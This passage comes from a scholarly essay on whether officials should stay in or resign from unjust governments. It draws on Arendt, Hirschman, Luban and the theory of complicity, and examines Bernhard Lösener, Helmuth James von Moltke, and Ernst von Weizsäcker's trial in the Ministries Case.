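Arendt directly attacked premise 5 in her best-known remark on the subject, that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason why even an official who remembers having chosen evil may never leave.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and loyalty makes them slower to leave. A customer who changes his brand of car no longer has to care how badly the old firm builds them, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. If he also believes that the policy will get worse without him, he may sincerely intend to leave once things become bad enough, yet take each deterioration as further evidence that the government needs him to stay.

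The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that Hirschman used loyalty to explain almost any outcome. He also pointed out that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, since people can resign and denounce the policy or stay and say nothing. Thomson's colleagues had often drifted into staying silently while believing they had chosen voice.

Hope helped keep the doubters in the administration. At a dinner in January 1965, Thomson privately told one of the administration's highest figures that he was worried about plans to bomb North Vietnam. The man told him not to worry, because a neutralist government would come to power in Saigon and politely invite the Americans out before the plans took effect. After the bombing started, many of the doubters, including Thomson, kept going because they believed there would be a peace conference within six months.

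Against Arendt, Luban found that neither of his two lawyers lost his moral bearings in office. He suspects that they kept their convictions by continually acting on them. But he chose them because both had a plausible claim to have achieved a lesser evil, and he says they were not representative. Their cases refute the claim that everyone who chooses the lesser evil forgets what he chose, but they don't show how common forgetting is. An official who wanted to guard against forgetting could write down, when he took the job, what would make him leave, and give the paper to someone outside the office.

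### The charge of clean hands

How much good a person could do after leaving office varies widely. Thomson's article is an example of what someone can do after leaving a democratic government. Under a dictatorship, a former official might hide people, join a conspiracy or go abroad, but he might also be unable to do anything.

Arendt admired people who withdrew from public life. By her account, they asked themselves whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things, and did not claim that they could do more good outside. They refused to murder because they were unwilling to live with a murderer, namely themselves. She thought complete powerlessness was a valid excuse for taking no responsibility for public affairs, and that it took some moral quality to admit being powerless.

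Arendt knew that critics would call her position "germ-proof moralism", the attitude of someone who will not dirty his hands. The charge has force, because if an official could have kept a family off a deportation list, their lives matter more than his peace of mind. Anyone who withdraws on Arendt's grounds has to admit that other people may suffer as a result.

Arendt had two answers. The first was that religious thought, more than philosophy, had refused compromises of this kind. Someone had told her that, according to the Talmud, a community asked to sacrifice one man for its own security must not surrender him. That forbids handing over a victim, but it is less clear that it forbids striking a name off a list that others have drawn up. Her second answer, the remark about forgetting, is a prediction about how people behave and can be wrong in a given case. So her argument is very strong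 against officials who chose victims or drafted the orders, and much weaker against an official who spent his days obstructing that work. She allowed that staying might have made political sense if the insiders had overthrown Hitler, or at least tried to, in the very early stages. But she noted that the people who used the argument had generally not been conspirators.

Arendt also limited most of what she wrote to totalitarian states, where every publicly significant job required open acceptance of the regime's principles. Luban reasons that if an official could do good even in Nazi Germany, he could certainly do so under a milder government. In a review of Luban for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Rebecca Roiphe suggests that Arendt may have been so strict because her example was so extreme. Roiphe still has some concern about milder settings, because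 people invent excuses more easily when less is at stake.

### Blame when staying was right

Even if all six premises hold and the official was right to stay, he may still deserve blame for some of what he did. Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin have developed a way to grade such blame. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their 2013 book, defines complicity as a secondary and at least potentially causal contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility. Someone who merely pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may be less than complicit, since he contributes nothing to it.

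The blame then depends on four measures, which Luban quotes from the book:

- **Badness:** how bad the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility:** how far the helper acted knowingly and voluntarily.
- **Contribution:** how much the helper's act added, or might have added, to the wrong.
- **Shared purpose:** how far the helper wanted what the main wrongdoer wanted.

How much a helper contributed to a harm depends on how close his act was to it, how often he repeated the act and whether anyone could have reversed it. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on their book, illustrates closeness with an assassination, in which firing the rifle counts for more than procuring it. The helper's part in the planning also matters. He may have made the plan or only taken it from others, and if he took it from others, he may have adopted it eagerly, accepted it or merely complied.

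These measures help separate claims that defendants ran together. Inner emigration, if proved, lowers only the degree of shared purpose. An official who detested the persecution of the Jews but drafted its decrees anyway contributed as much as a colleague who believed in it, and acted just as knowingly. A threat to his life would lower his responsibility. Softening a decree is relevant to his contribution, but Luban points out that the harm a drafter prevents does not cancel the harm he causes. The official still wrote the clause even if someone else would have written it in his place, perhaps in harsher words.

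Luban borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's phrase "moral remainder" for what is left over when two duties conflict and a person rightly follows the weightier one. The other duty still gives him reason for regret, and often something to explain or repair. An official who had stayed for good reasons would be expected to know what he had signed and to be sorry about it. Arendt noticed that this rarely happened in postwar Germany, where innocent people assured each other of their guilt and very few of the criminals showed any remorse.

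In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it helps to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one built on cruelty and humiliation. He holds that nobody should ever make such a compromise, whatever it achieves. Yet, as Luban reports, Margalit regards a deal with the Nazis to save people from death and humiliation as bad but not rotten. The distinction works well for a single bargain, such as a ransom, but is harder to apply to an official post, because the same official may sometimes rescue people but spend most of their time keeping the regime running.

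### A worked example

Whether an official should stay, as distinct from how much he is to blame, depends on three quantities. G is the expected harm he prevents by staying, compared with his likely replacement. C is the harm he adds through skill and respectability that only he can supply. O is the good he would do if he left. He should stay only if G > C + O.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official who leaves has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a zealot who would do 100 units more harm than he does, and an 80 per cent chance of being replaced by someone who would soften the policy exactly as much as he does. The harm he can expect to prevent by staying is then G = (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 0) = 20. If C is 15 and O is 10, the downsides of staying total 25, so he should leave, even though a zealot would be far worse.

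Small changes reverse the answer. With C and O fixed, staying becomes better once the chance of a zealot passes 25 per cent.

| Invented case | G | C | O | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 15 | 10 | Leave |
| Chance of a zealot rises to 30 per cent | 30 | 15 | 10 | Stay |
| The official could do nothing useful outside | 20 | 15 | 0 | Stay |
| Zealot at 30 per cent, but the official is famous and lends the regime his name | 30 | 40 | 10 | Leave |
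| Zealot at 20 per cent, plus a 10 per cent chance of a successor who does 50 units less harm | 15 | 15 | 10 | Leave |

The official himself has to guess how likely a zealot would be to replace him if he resigned, and he keeps his salary and rank if he guesses high. Raising his guess from 20 to 30 per cent is enough to turn a reason for resigning into a duty to stay, and he could raise it without noticing.

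It is also easy to count the same harm twice. If the official resigns and the regime loses the use of his good name, C already includes that loss as harm he stops adding. O should include only the further effects of what he says or does afterwards. His skill can also be counted twice. If the figure of 100 already allows for the zealot's incompetence, the calculation for that case already includes the official's competence, and C should include it only for the 80 per cent chance of an ordinary successor.

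Harm that any successor would have done equally should not affect an official's choice between staying and resigning. Suppose he drafts a decree that does 60 units of harm, and his successor would have drafted the same one. The 60 units of harm occur whether he stays or leaves. They still count when other people judge what he did, because he drafted the decree.

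## Softening persecution from a legal desk: Bernhard Lösener and Helmuth James von Moltke

Bernhard Lösener drafted anti-Jewish laws and decrees in the interior ministry for ten years. He wrote in a 1950 memoir that a zealous party member in his place "would have brought additional and untold misfortune to countless people". Helmuth James von Moltke spent most of the war in military intelligence, trying to make the German armed forces obey international law. Both men stayed to soften what the regime did, and both probably saved lives, but Lösener also wrote the measures he was softening.

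### Drafting the Nuremberg Laws

Lösener, a customs official with a doctorate in law, joined the ministry in April 1933 and soon became its specialist on Jewish affairs. He had joined the Nazi Party two or three years earlier, when Prussian officials could still lose their jobs for being members. He said afterwards that he had joined despite the party's antisemitism, because he hoped Hitler would end unemployment and street fighting. By his account, he got the ministry post by accident, when a superior asked him to clear a backlog of letters proposing solutions to the "Jewish question". The historian Cornelia Essner, whose work Luban draws on, thinks he got the job because of a speech that his memoir leaves out. In 1931 he had lectured an audience of 450 on race and the Jews, and he boasted that most of them then joined the party.

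The memoir is also the main source for how the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 were drafted. Late on 13 September, Lösener's superior telephoned and told him to fly to Nuremberg in the morning. Hitler wanted to announce new race laws at the party rally, but nobody had written them yet. Over two days Lösener and other officials produced four versions of varying severity. Hitler chose the mildest, and Lösener took some of the credit. The laws banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and other Germans, and took away Jews' full citizenship.

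Historians doubt that the drafting was so improvised. The ministries had been preparing such laws for some time, and the papers Lösener fetched from his office that night probably included this earlier work. Nobody has found the four drafts. At a meeting in June 1934, a commission on criminal law argued at length over whether to make sex between Jews and other Germans a crime. The minutes weaken his story of a frantic weekend but support his claim to have resisted, because they record him opposing the idea fifteen months before the laws.

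Essner calls the memoir a mixture of poetry and truth. In his introduction to the English edition, *Legislating the Holocaust*, the historian Karl Schleunes accepts that it is self-serving but ranks it among the most important surviving documents on the inner workings of the regime, because Lösener was close to the lawmaking for a decade. The memoir first appeared in 1961, nine years after his death, because people defending his former colleague Hans Globke, by then the West German chancellor's chief of staff, wanted it in print. It is probably a better guide to who quarrelled with whom than to how much Lösener achieved. He claimed, for example, to have belonged from 1936 to the resistance circle around Carl Goerdeler, a former mayor of Leipzig, but the standard histories of that circle do not mention him.

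### The fight over the Mischlinge

The laws needed a definition of a Jew. Under the civil service law of 1933, one Jewish grandparent had been enough. Gerhard Wagner, the head of the Reich's doctors, and Joseph Goebbels now wanted one Jewish great-grandparent to be enough, and Julius Streicher, a notorious Jew-baiter in the party, wanted to count any Jewish ancestry. Lösener argued for the narrowest definition he could get. The decree of 14 November 1935 required three Jewish grandparents, although it also covered people who practised Judaism and had two. Most others with one or two Jewish grandparents became *Mischlinge*, people of "mixed blood", who faced fewer restrictions. Lösener estimated that he had kept 100,000 "half-Jews" out of the main category.

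Lösener warned that a wide definition of who counted as Jewish would turn every German family with a Jewish relative against the regime. He never appealed to humanity, because he thought that anyone who mentioned pity to Hitler would lose the argument. Many state officials had similar practical worries, particularly about opinion abroad, so the moderate position was the ministry's as well as his own.

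Lösener also believed that the laws would help the Jews they did cover, by giving them a fixed legal position that local party bosses had to respect. In a 1935 article for administrative lawyers, he wrote that Hitler meant the laws to begin peaceful relations between the two peoples. A national organisation of German Jews expressed a similar hope. Lösener had fought for a paragraph cancelling the "Aryan clauses" in the rules of private clubs, but within weeks Hitler gave an oral order not to enforce it. Lösener went on publishing a commentary on the laws that gave no hint of this order. Luban calls his faith in legal rules self-deception, since laws that enshrined racism prepared the public for something worse.

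### Stuckart and the sterilisation letter

From 1935 Lösener's superior was Wilhelm Stuckart, whom he regarded as an ally. Stuckart had lost his previous post after a quarrel with the education minister, and Jasch's chapter on his career, *Definition, Ausgrenzung, Entrechtung und Deportation der Juden*, describes how he worked his way back. In January 1935 he sent Hitler 19 pages on how the state could take control of the Protestant church, in which he denounced its dissident clergy as political enemies in disguise. Hitler received him, and Stuckart then submitted a milder version. Jasch finds that Stuckart also used radical proposals to prove his loyalty in his later work on Jewish policy. Stuckart joined the SS in 1936. He liked everything to be done in legal form, and Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, remembered him as a fussy "law uncle".

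It is hard to tell which of the ministry's harsh proposals were tactical. Early in 1942, after the mass murder of Jews had begun, Lösener drafted a letter for Stuckart to sign that recommended sterilising all the half-Jews. After the war, he testified that this was a ruse to save them from death. He said that he and Stuckart had first satisfied themselves that sterilisation on that scale was technically impossible, and that the plan "had to be made rather tasty" for Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the SS security office.

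The regime never carried out the mass sterilisation, which is consistent with Lösener's account but also with a sincere proposal that proved impractical. Either way, the ministry had agreed in writing that the state could mutilate these people, and its protection of them then depended on a technical obstacle that someone might have removed.

Lösener testified for the prosecution at Stuckart's trial, though his testimony arguably helped Stuckart more than it hurt him. The judges convicted Stuckart and sentenced him to the three years and ten months he had already served. The sentence was light, but the judges had not accepted softening persecution as a complete defence.

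### Did he save 20,000 people?

Lösener thought his most important success was persuading Himmler to exempt Jews with non-Jewish spouses from deportation to the death camps. He estimated that this saved 20,000 people. In 1939 he had kept some of these families out of ghetto housing by arguing that it would be wrong to confine the "Aryan" spouse and the children.

Luban accepts that Lösener probably saved many people but doubts the number he claimed. About 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many of them in hiding, and Lösener claimed to have saved about that many through a single exemption. He took his figures from race registers and census counts, but belonging to a protected category did not guarantee survival. Himmler may also have had his own reasons for the exemption, and people other than Lösener were lobbying him.

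Lösener's departure offers a rough test of his importance. He left the post in March 1943, and the regime did not deport Germany's half-Jews as a group in the remaining two years of the war. If he had been their only protection, they would probably have been deported after he left. The rules he had won may have been strong enough to last without him, or other people and considerations may have been protecting them all along. The regime would very likely have turned on the *Mischlinge* after a German victory, so his achievement also depended on Germany losing the war, which he could not have counted on in 1935.

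Lösener's replacement would not necessarily have been a zealot, either. When Lösener asked to leave, Stuckart complained that Lösener's rigid attachment to the Nuremberg Laws had annoyed people and kept the two of them from achieving more. Luban also asks what Lösener was doing for the rest of his ten years. The battles he described were intermittent, and his memoir contains little about the ordinary work of his desk, which was writing anti-Jewish legislation. A full account of the harm and good he did would have to include that work.

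These objections do not rule out a smaller claim. Lösener argued for the narrow definition when powerful people in the party wanted a much wider one, and that definition kept people with one or two Jewish grandparents mostly outside the group that the regime later deported.

Shortly before Christmas 1941, Lösener learned that the SS had shot German Jews near Riga, and he asked for a transfer. Stuckart pointed out that the killings had been ordered at the highest level. Lösener answered that there was a judge in his own breast who told him what to do. But he seems to have worried mainly that people would connect his name with the murders, and he wanted his transfer publicised. He went on handling the desk's urgent business for the fifteen months the transfer took to come through, and he drafted the sterilisation letter after he had asked to leave.

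According to an archive note on Oorlogsbronnen.nl, a Dutch portal for wartime records, the police arrested Lösener in November 1944 for hiding a couple implicated in the July plot against Hitler. He survived prison, came through denazification unharmed, worked briefly for a Jewish relief organisation, and returned to government service.

### Moltke's interventions

Moltke came from a famous military family. His mother's family was English-speaking, and he had qualified as a barrister in London. In the 1930s his Berlin law firm helped Jews and others to leave Germany. He considered emigrating too, but in 1939 he became a civilian adviser on international law in the *Abwehr*, the military intelligence service. He never joined the Nazi Party.

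Moltke described many of his cases in letters to his wife, Freya, within a day or two of the events. His English friends Michael Balfour and Julian Frisby added other cases in their 1972 biography of him.

| Date | Issue | What Moltke did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1939 | A measure on economic warfare | Opposed it alone against 25, then went to his chief | Won within days, but similar measures followed |
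| March 1940 | Probably the shooting of French prisoners | Lost in committee, recorded his dissent and won over an admiral | Hitler issued an order with Moltke's conclusion the next day |
| April 1941 | An order for the Gestapo to assassinate the British ambassador to Switzerland | Opposed it | The killing did not go ahead |
| 1941 | Revenge on prisoners of war | Wrote a memorandum calling it illegal | General Keitel, head of the high command, brushed it aside |
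| September 1941 | A plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for each German soldier killed | Opposed it | The plan stopped |
| November 1941 | A decree stripping Jews abroad, including deported Jews, of citizenship | Opposed it alone against 24 | A short delay; the decree came out on 25 November |
| Autumn 1942 | Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos | Got his superior, Leopold Bürkner, to sign an objection | The order stood |
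| April 1943 | Forced labour for Dutch, French and Belgian civilians | Worked to delay it | Ten more days at home for several hundred thousand people |

The citizenship decree, whose wording Kritzinger had adjusted, came from Lösener's ministry. Moltke attacked the whole measure and delayed it by less than three weeks.

Moltke's letters are much better evidence than Lösener's memoir, because he wrote them secretly at the time and recorded his defeats along with his successes. But they give only his side. Luban points out that other people may have influenced Himmler, and Hitler may likewise have had several reasons to issue the order of March 1940.

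In meetings Moltke argued that obeying international law helped the war effort. With Bürkner in 1942 he instead argued that some moral commands held even against an order from Hitler, and Bürkner then signed. Moltke also worried about his own guilt. In October 1941 he asked Freya whether he could know of the murders in Poland and Russia and still sit drinking tea in a heated flat. But he believed that decent people had a duty to keep crime within bounds, and he never resigned.

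Moltke kept his post for more than four years despite his open objections in committee. The Gestapo arrested him in January 1944 for warning an acquaintance about an informer. After the July plot, in which he took no part, investigators uncovered the Kreisau Circle, a group he had secretly gathered to plan a democratic Germany. The People's Court sentenced him to death in January 1945, and the regime executed him that month.

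### How much blame

Luban applies Lepora and Goodin's four measures of blame to both men. Badness does not lessen the blame for either, since Lösener's ministry was persecuting the Jews and Moltke worked for armed forces that were committing war crimes. Responsibility does not lessen it either. Lösener wrote that leaving the party would have ruined his family, but he could have left his legal desk, as he eventually did.

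Lösener wrote persecuting clauses as well as exceptions to them, whereas Luban finds that Moltke contributed nothing to the army's crimes, except possibly his good name. That possible exception matters because outsiders could see only where Moltke was employed. Friedrich Reck, a conservative who loathed Hitler, wrote in his diary in July 1944 that Moltke and men like him had for years been the "cover" for the regime's crimes. The charge was unfair, since Reck almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's legal work.

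Lösener agreed with a good part of the Nazi programme but objected to its cruelty. He wanted a Germany in which Jews lived apart as second-class nationals, in tolerable conditions. A pamphlet he wrote in 1936 argued that race was the proper basis of citizenship, but denied that Germans and Jews differed in absolute worth. Moltke did not share the Nazis' ideology, and Luban says that he shared no purposes with them at all. But in October 1941 Moltke called reports that the Red Army was weaker than expected "excellent news". He did not yet want Germany to lose the campaign in which many of the crimes were taking place.

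### Luban's conditions for staying

Luban concludes that an official may stay only if he constantly tries to prevent some concrete harm, keeps his moral judgement, has allies or at least silent sympathisers, and has real room for manoeuvre.

Lösener had considerable freedom to act inside his ministry, where Stuckart and several colleagues protected him, but little outside it. Jasch describes how the ministry lost influence to the party, the SS and Hitler's special agencies, even as Stuckart's own position grew stronger. Moltke had a famous name and worked in a sympathetic service, the *Abwehr*, which kept its personnel files out of the Gestapo's hands. Yet most of the officials he faced in committee were not sympathisers, and Luban argues that Moltke created some of his freedom to act by speaking up. Moltke told his wife that once one man takes a stand, a surprising number of others will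 follow. But in the economic warfare and prisoner cases he won by appealing above the committee, so access to a superior may have mattered more than his example.

Lösener and Moltke were unusual men. Their cases can show that staying in office sometimes does good, but not that Luban's conditions are right, because he did not compare the two men with officials who met the same conditions and achieved nothing.

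Lösener is also a doubtful example of someone whose judgement stayed intact. Luban thinks he kept his principles, but those principles had always allowed the state to sort its citizens by race, and they did not stop him from drafting the sterilisation letter.

An official also has to judge for himself whether he meets the conditions. Erica Newland, a lawyer in the US Justice Department from 2016 to 2018, recognised this problem from her own service in *Response* (Newland 2021), her reply to Luban. She had earlier told a journalist that if she had stayed, she would have become the kind of official who pushed for exceptions to the Nuremberg Laws and felt that those exceptions justified having worked for the regime from the start.

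## The diplomat who said yes and meant no: the trial of Ernst von Weizsäcker

Ernst von Weizsäcker had to tell his story as a defendant in the Ministries Case, whereas Lösener had told his in a memoir and as a witness at someone else's trial. The three American judges could compare Weizsäcker's account with the files of his own ministry. He joined the Foreign Office in 1920 and later served as German minister in Norway and Switzerland. From April 1938 until the spring of 1943 he was State Secretary, second only to the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, and every division of the ministry reported to him. He then became ambassador to the Vatican.

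Weizsäcker disputed little of what the files showed about his outward conduct. He agreed that he had known of Hitler's plans for aggression and had often looked like a willing collaborator. Christianson, Maguire and Powers (1949), in their *Judgment*, held that the papers he had signed or initialled would compel a conviction unless he could explain them. He said he had been sabotaging the policy he appeared to carry out, and had joined generals and the intelligence chief Wilhelm Canaris in plans to remove Hitler by a coup.

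### How the judges tested the defence

The judges observed that claiming to have meant "no" whenever one said "yes" is a defence "readily available to the most guilty". They would treat it with suspicion and accept it "only when fully corroborated". Weizsäcker's manner in court did not help him. He was extremely cautious under cross-examination, could not recall important events, and wanted to see the documents before he would testify about them. He had also said nothing about the resistance when he testified at an earlier Nuremberg trial or wrote affidavits to help former subordinates through denazification, and he told the court, "I am not a man to boast about himself."

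The judges accepted that nobody plotting against a dictator could leave clear evidence of it. They went through the invasions one at a time and compared Weizsäcker's claims with what he had done. Where they could, they relied on documents from the time and on foreign officials rather than on his associates' later recollections. They gave little weight to affidavits from Carl Burckhardt, the Swiss former commissioner for Danzig, because he did not appear for cross-examination. They were also wary of four memoranda that Weizsäcker had written around the outbreak of war and that had been in safekeeping since 1939. These recorded his efforts for peace so neatly that the judges called them "suspiciously 'pat'", and they accepted them only because other sources confirmed most of the contents.

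### The warnings to London

In July 1938 Ribbentrop boasted that Germany could win a major war over Czechoslovakia. Weizsäcker answered that he did not believe it, and that even if their task was to fool foreign countries, "it was our duty not to fool ourselves". In a secret report at the end of August he predicted that an invasion would bring in the Western powers and sooner or later end in German capitulation.

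Meanwhile two brothers in the German diplomatic service, Erich Kordt at the ministry in Berlin and Theodor Kordt at the embassy in London, were warning the British. On 5 September 1938 Theodor told Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, that Hitler was about to attack Czechoslovakia. Both brothers also passed information to Robert Vansittart, the British government's chief diplomatic adviser. Halifax confirmed in writing that he remembered receiving Erich's information, and the judges had no doubt that the Kordts were Weizsäcker's confidants and messengers. The Bishop of Chichester, who had been in touch with the German opposition, said in a deposition that Weizsäcker had done all he could to prevent war. Ulrich von Hassell, a diplomat whom the regime executed after the July plot of 1944, recorded in his diary that Weizsäcker complained on 16 September 1938 that Neville Chamberlain,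 the British prime minister, had apparently not made it clear enough that Britain would fight.

The judges cleared him over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region that Britain and France let Hitler annex at Munich that month. The evidence was good, though not all of it was first-hand. Halifax had never dealt with Weizsäcker officially and was repeating what his advisers and the ambassador in Berlin had told him. Vansittart, who had received the Kordts' warnings, thought Weizsäcker "the chief executant of Ribbentrop's policy". Weizsäcker's objections to Ribbentrop concerned the risk of losing. In August he advised waiting until the English lost interest in the Czechs and would tolerate a German move. He may have thought, as Lösener did about Hitler, that Ribbentrop would listen only to practical arguments, but he would have written the same thing if he had minded the danger more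 than the aggression.

His conduct after Munich points towards the less flattering reading. The Munich powers had envisaged an international guarantee for what remained of Czechoslovakia. When the French ambassador, Robert Coulondre, raised it in December 1938, Weizsäcker asked with a smile whether the matter could be forgotten. German troops occupied the Czech lands in March 1939. Coulondre protested, and Weizsäcker told him to "abstain from giving us any lessons". Three days later Weizsäcker refused to accept a French note of protest and insisted that the Czech president had come to Berlin of his own free will to put his country in Hitler's hands. He admitted at the trial that this was untrue.

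Weizsäcker testified that he had tried to prevent this invasion too. He had commissioned a report on how willing the Czechs were to cooperate, asked a colleague who was going to Switzerland to try to get a leading British figure sent to Berlin, and made a significant gesture to the Italian ambassador. The judges called these steps "anemic" compared with what he had done before Munich. In their view, he had obviously done less because in 1938 he had expected Britain and France to fight and Germany to lose, but by 1939 he thought that danger had passed. They ruled that "silent disapproval is not a defense to action" and convicted him of taking part in the aggression.

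When a wider war threatened over Poland, he again worked to prevent it. In mid-August 1939, about a week before Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact, he warned the British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, that Soviet help for the Poles would be negligible and that Moscow would end up sharing the spoils. He had earlier told Theodor Kordt to urge the British to hurry their own negotiations with Moscow. On 31 August, the last day of peace, he sent Hassell to see Henderson and to try to reach Hermann Göring, who seemed less keen on war than Ribbentrop.

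He also encouraged the Italian ambassador, Bernardo Attolico, to get Mussolini to intervene. Some of the best corroboration for this comes from the diary of Galeazzo Ciano, the Italian foreign minister. On 28 July Ciano complained that Attolico was frightened by his own shadow and was probably working with somebody in the German Foreign Ministry to save Italy from a danger that did not exist. Ciano did not name the German official and had no reason to invent an alibi for him.

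The judges concluded that Weizsäcker had used every means in his power to prevent the attack on Poland, and acquitted him even though he had failed. They also acquitted him over the other invasions, but not always because they accepted that he had obstructed them. The prosecution had not shown, for example, that he knew Hitler meant to invade Austria.

### Good intentions and duress

The judges rejected the claim that "good intentions render innocent that which is otherwise criminal". They held that a person could not be excused for serious crimes because he hoped to prevent other crimes, or because he was kind to individuals while taking part in crimes against "the unknown many". The second point ruled out a defence that many officials had based on their help for Jewish friends.

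This rule is compatible with the acquittal over Poland because, on that charge, the judges found that Weizsäcker's acts, taken together, had hindered the crime itself. The rule covers an official who helps with one crime to keep the chance of stopping another. It denies him an acquittal, but his motive may still reduce his sentence.

Several defendants also said they had acted under duress because they could not resign or refuse. The judges rejected this defence in every case. Hitler may have turned down offers of resignation, but the former finance minister, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, admitted that there were other ways to be relieved. The judges reasoned that no superior would have kept an official who constantly objected to criminal programmes and failed to cooperate. Instead, each defendant had said as little as possible and had put any dissent in words "as soft and innocuous as he could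 find".

Moltke objected openly in committee for more than four years and kept his post, so the judges may have been wrong to think that a man who constantly objected would lose his job. Moltke's case makes a plea of duress even harder to accept, and losing a post is in any case a much smaller threat than the law normally requires. By Weizsäcker's own account, he offered Ribbentrop his resignation on 31 August 1939, telling him that he would be a swine not to say what he thought.

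### "No objection"

Weizsäcker's conviction stood only on the count concerning the deportation of Jews. Martin Luther, who headed Department Germany and represented the ministry at the Wannsee conference in January 1942, handled much of this work. Luther was formally Weizsäcker's subordinate but often took instructions directly from Ribbentrop. The judges accepted that Weizsäcker had neither started the programme nor approved of it in his heart. They asked whether he knew about it and had substantially helped.

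The judges found that Weizsäcker knew enough, since he had received reports of the SS killing squads murdering Jews in Poland, the Baltic states and further east. In October 1941 he also learned from the Swedish minister, whose country represented Dutch interests in Germany, that more than 400 of some 600 deported Dutch Jews had already died in the Mauthausen concentration camp. Most were young men, and the deaths seemed to fall on particular days.

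On 9 March 1942 Adolf Eichmann wrote to the Foreign Office that the SS intended to send 1,000 French and stateless Jews to Auschwitz, and asked whether the ministry had any objection. The Germans had arrested these people in France the year before. On 11 March the SS asked to add another 5,000. Luther wired the German embassy in Paris for its opinion the same day, and the embassy had no objection. Ernst Woermann, the head of the political department, approved a draft reply stating that the ministry had "no misgivings". Weizsäcker changed this to "no objections" and added a note about the police. The two sides later disputed how to translate the note. On 20 March Luther's assistant Franz Rademacher sent the SS the ministry's answer, which covered all 6,000 people.

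Weizsäcker told the court that the Germans were frequently shooting hostages in France, so Jews already interned there might have been safer in the East. He said this was probably why he had not objected. He added that the name Auschwitz had meant nothing to anybody at the time. The judges were willing to assume that he had not known it was a death camp, but this made no difference because he did know what happened to Jews in the hands of the SS.

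He also argued that the Foreign Office could not have stopped the deportation. The judges replied that Eichmann had asked for its view. In December 1949, when they ruled on the defence's request to overturn the convictions, they added that only the Foreign Office had the right to advise the government whether an act broke international law (Christianson, Maguire and Powers, 1949, *Orders and Memoranda on the Motions of Individual Defendants*). Deporting civilians from occupied France plainly did, and neither man claimed otherwise. In the judges' view, if the two men had reported this truthfully and the SS had gone ahead anyway, they would have done their duty and deserved an acquittal. The judges wrote that "there is a vast difference between saying 'no' and saying 'no objection,'" and that the men's answer had given the go-ahead.

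On this reasoning, it did not matter whether an objection would have worked. The judges gave the same answer to the claim that the regime had already decided on the deportation before "4 March 1941". The year should presumably be 1942, since Eichmann's letters and the ministry's reply all date from March of that year.

Weizsäcker gave two reasons for having stayed in office despite his reservations. He could hold the opposition together by keeping its members in useful positions and passing on information, and he might be able to help negotiate a peace. The judges wrote "We believe him" and said these reasons should count in mitigation. But the *Judgment* held that nobody may consent to murder because he "hopes eventually to be able to rid society of the chief murderer", since the murder was imminent and getting rid of Hitler was only a hope. Fabian von Schlabrendorff, one of Weizsäcker's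 own witnesses and a participant in the July plot, testified that belonging to the resistance did not justify joining in a programme to murder Jews.

Weizsäcker had dealt with deportations or persecution in many other countries, and the judges acquitted him in most of those cases.

| Episode | Weizsäcker's part | Finding and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion of Jews from Baden and the Saar to France, 1940 | Passed on Ribbentrop's refusal to take them back | Not guilty: a local party leader had started it and Ribbentrop made the decision |
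| Shooting of Jewish men in Serbia, 1941 | Knew of the proposal; said his ministry had no authority over it | Not guilty: he had kept out of it |
| Deportation of 6,000 Jews from France, March 1942 | Approved the answer "no objections" | Guilty |
| Plan to strip Dutch Jews of their nationality, summer 1942 | Asked the legal division for an opinion | Not guilty: the opinion helped to stop the decree |
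| Pressure on Hungary to hand over its Jews, October 1942 | Complained to the Hungarian minister about his country's policy | Not guilty: Hungary refused, and the deportations began only in 1944 |
| Swedish offer to take Norwegian Jews, December 1942 | Refused to discuss it officially | Not guilty: Sweden had no legal right to intervene |

Luther wrote in a report of August 1942 that Weizsäcker and Woermann had also approved an instruction to ask Slovakia for 20,000 young, strong Jews to deport. Weizsäcker denied having seen the report, but one copy was marked in brown pencil, the colour Ribbentrop had assigned to him. The judges also thought Luther was unlikely to have dared to misreport his superiors' actions to Ribbentrop. They found Weizsäcker guilty over the French deportation "and like instances", but did not list all of those instances.

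### The order of December 1949

On 14 April 1949 the tribunal sentenced Weizsäcker to seven years, counted from July 1947. On 12 December it set aside his conviction over Czechoslovakia, upheld his conviction over deportations and cut the sentence to five years.

The judges still did not think that Weizsäcker had resisted the occupation of the Czech lands, and they still considered his efforts to warn the Western powers half-hearted. But he had taken no part in planning the invasion or in bullying the Czech president. He would have been guilty if he had deceived the Czechs, the British or the French beforehand, but on a second reading of the documents the judges found that he had not. His cold, dismissive replies about the guarantee had made it clear to London and Paris that Germany no longer accepted it, and he had told his worst lies after the troops marched in.

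The judges also softened their criticism of Weizsäcker's evasiveness after learning that his American and German lawyers had advised him not to testify about events until he had seen the documents. They called this advice improper, but it partly explained why he had been evasive.

William Christianson, the presiding judge, disagreed with clearing Weizsäcker over Czechoslovakia and wrote that reviewing the evidence had strengthened his belief in Weizsäcker's guilt. His dissent appears just above Robert Maguire's signature in the printed order, so it is easy to mistake it for Maguire's. Maguire had voted for the conviction in April and now voted to set it aside. In a separate memorandum, *United States v Weizsaecker* (1949), Christianson also objected when his colleagues cleared Woermann over Poland.

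The third judge, Leon Powers, had opposed most of the convictions from the start, and his *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Powers* ran to 126 pages. He accused his colleagues of applying "a strange doctrine" of mass guilt, under which a defendant who "knew of crime anywhere in the Government and remained at his post" became guilty of that crime, according to an Associated Press report in the Wanganui Chronicle, *Judge Protests at Convictions of Most of Nazi Defendants* (1949). On the French deportation, he argued that the Foreign Office could object only on grounds of foreign policy and had no such grounds, so its "so-called consent" merely acknowledged that it had no right to object.

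Weizsäcker left prison in October 1950, having served a little over three years.

### Whether the court wronged him

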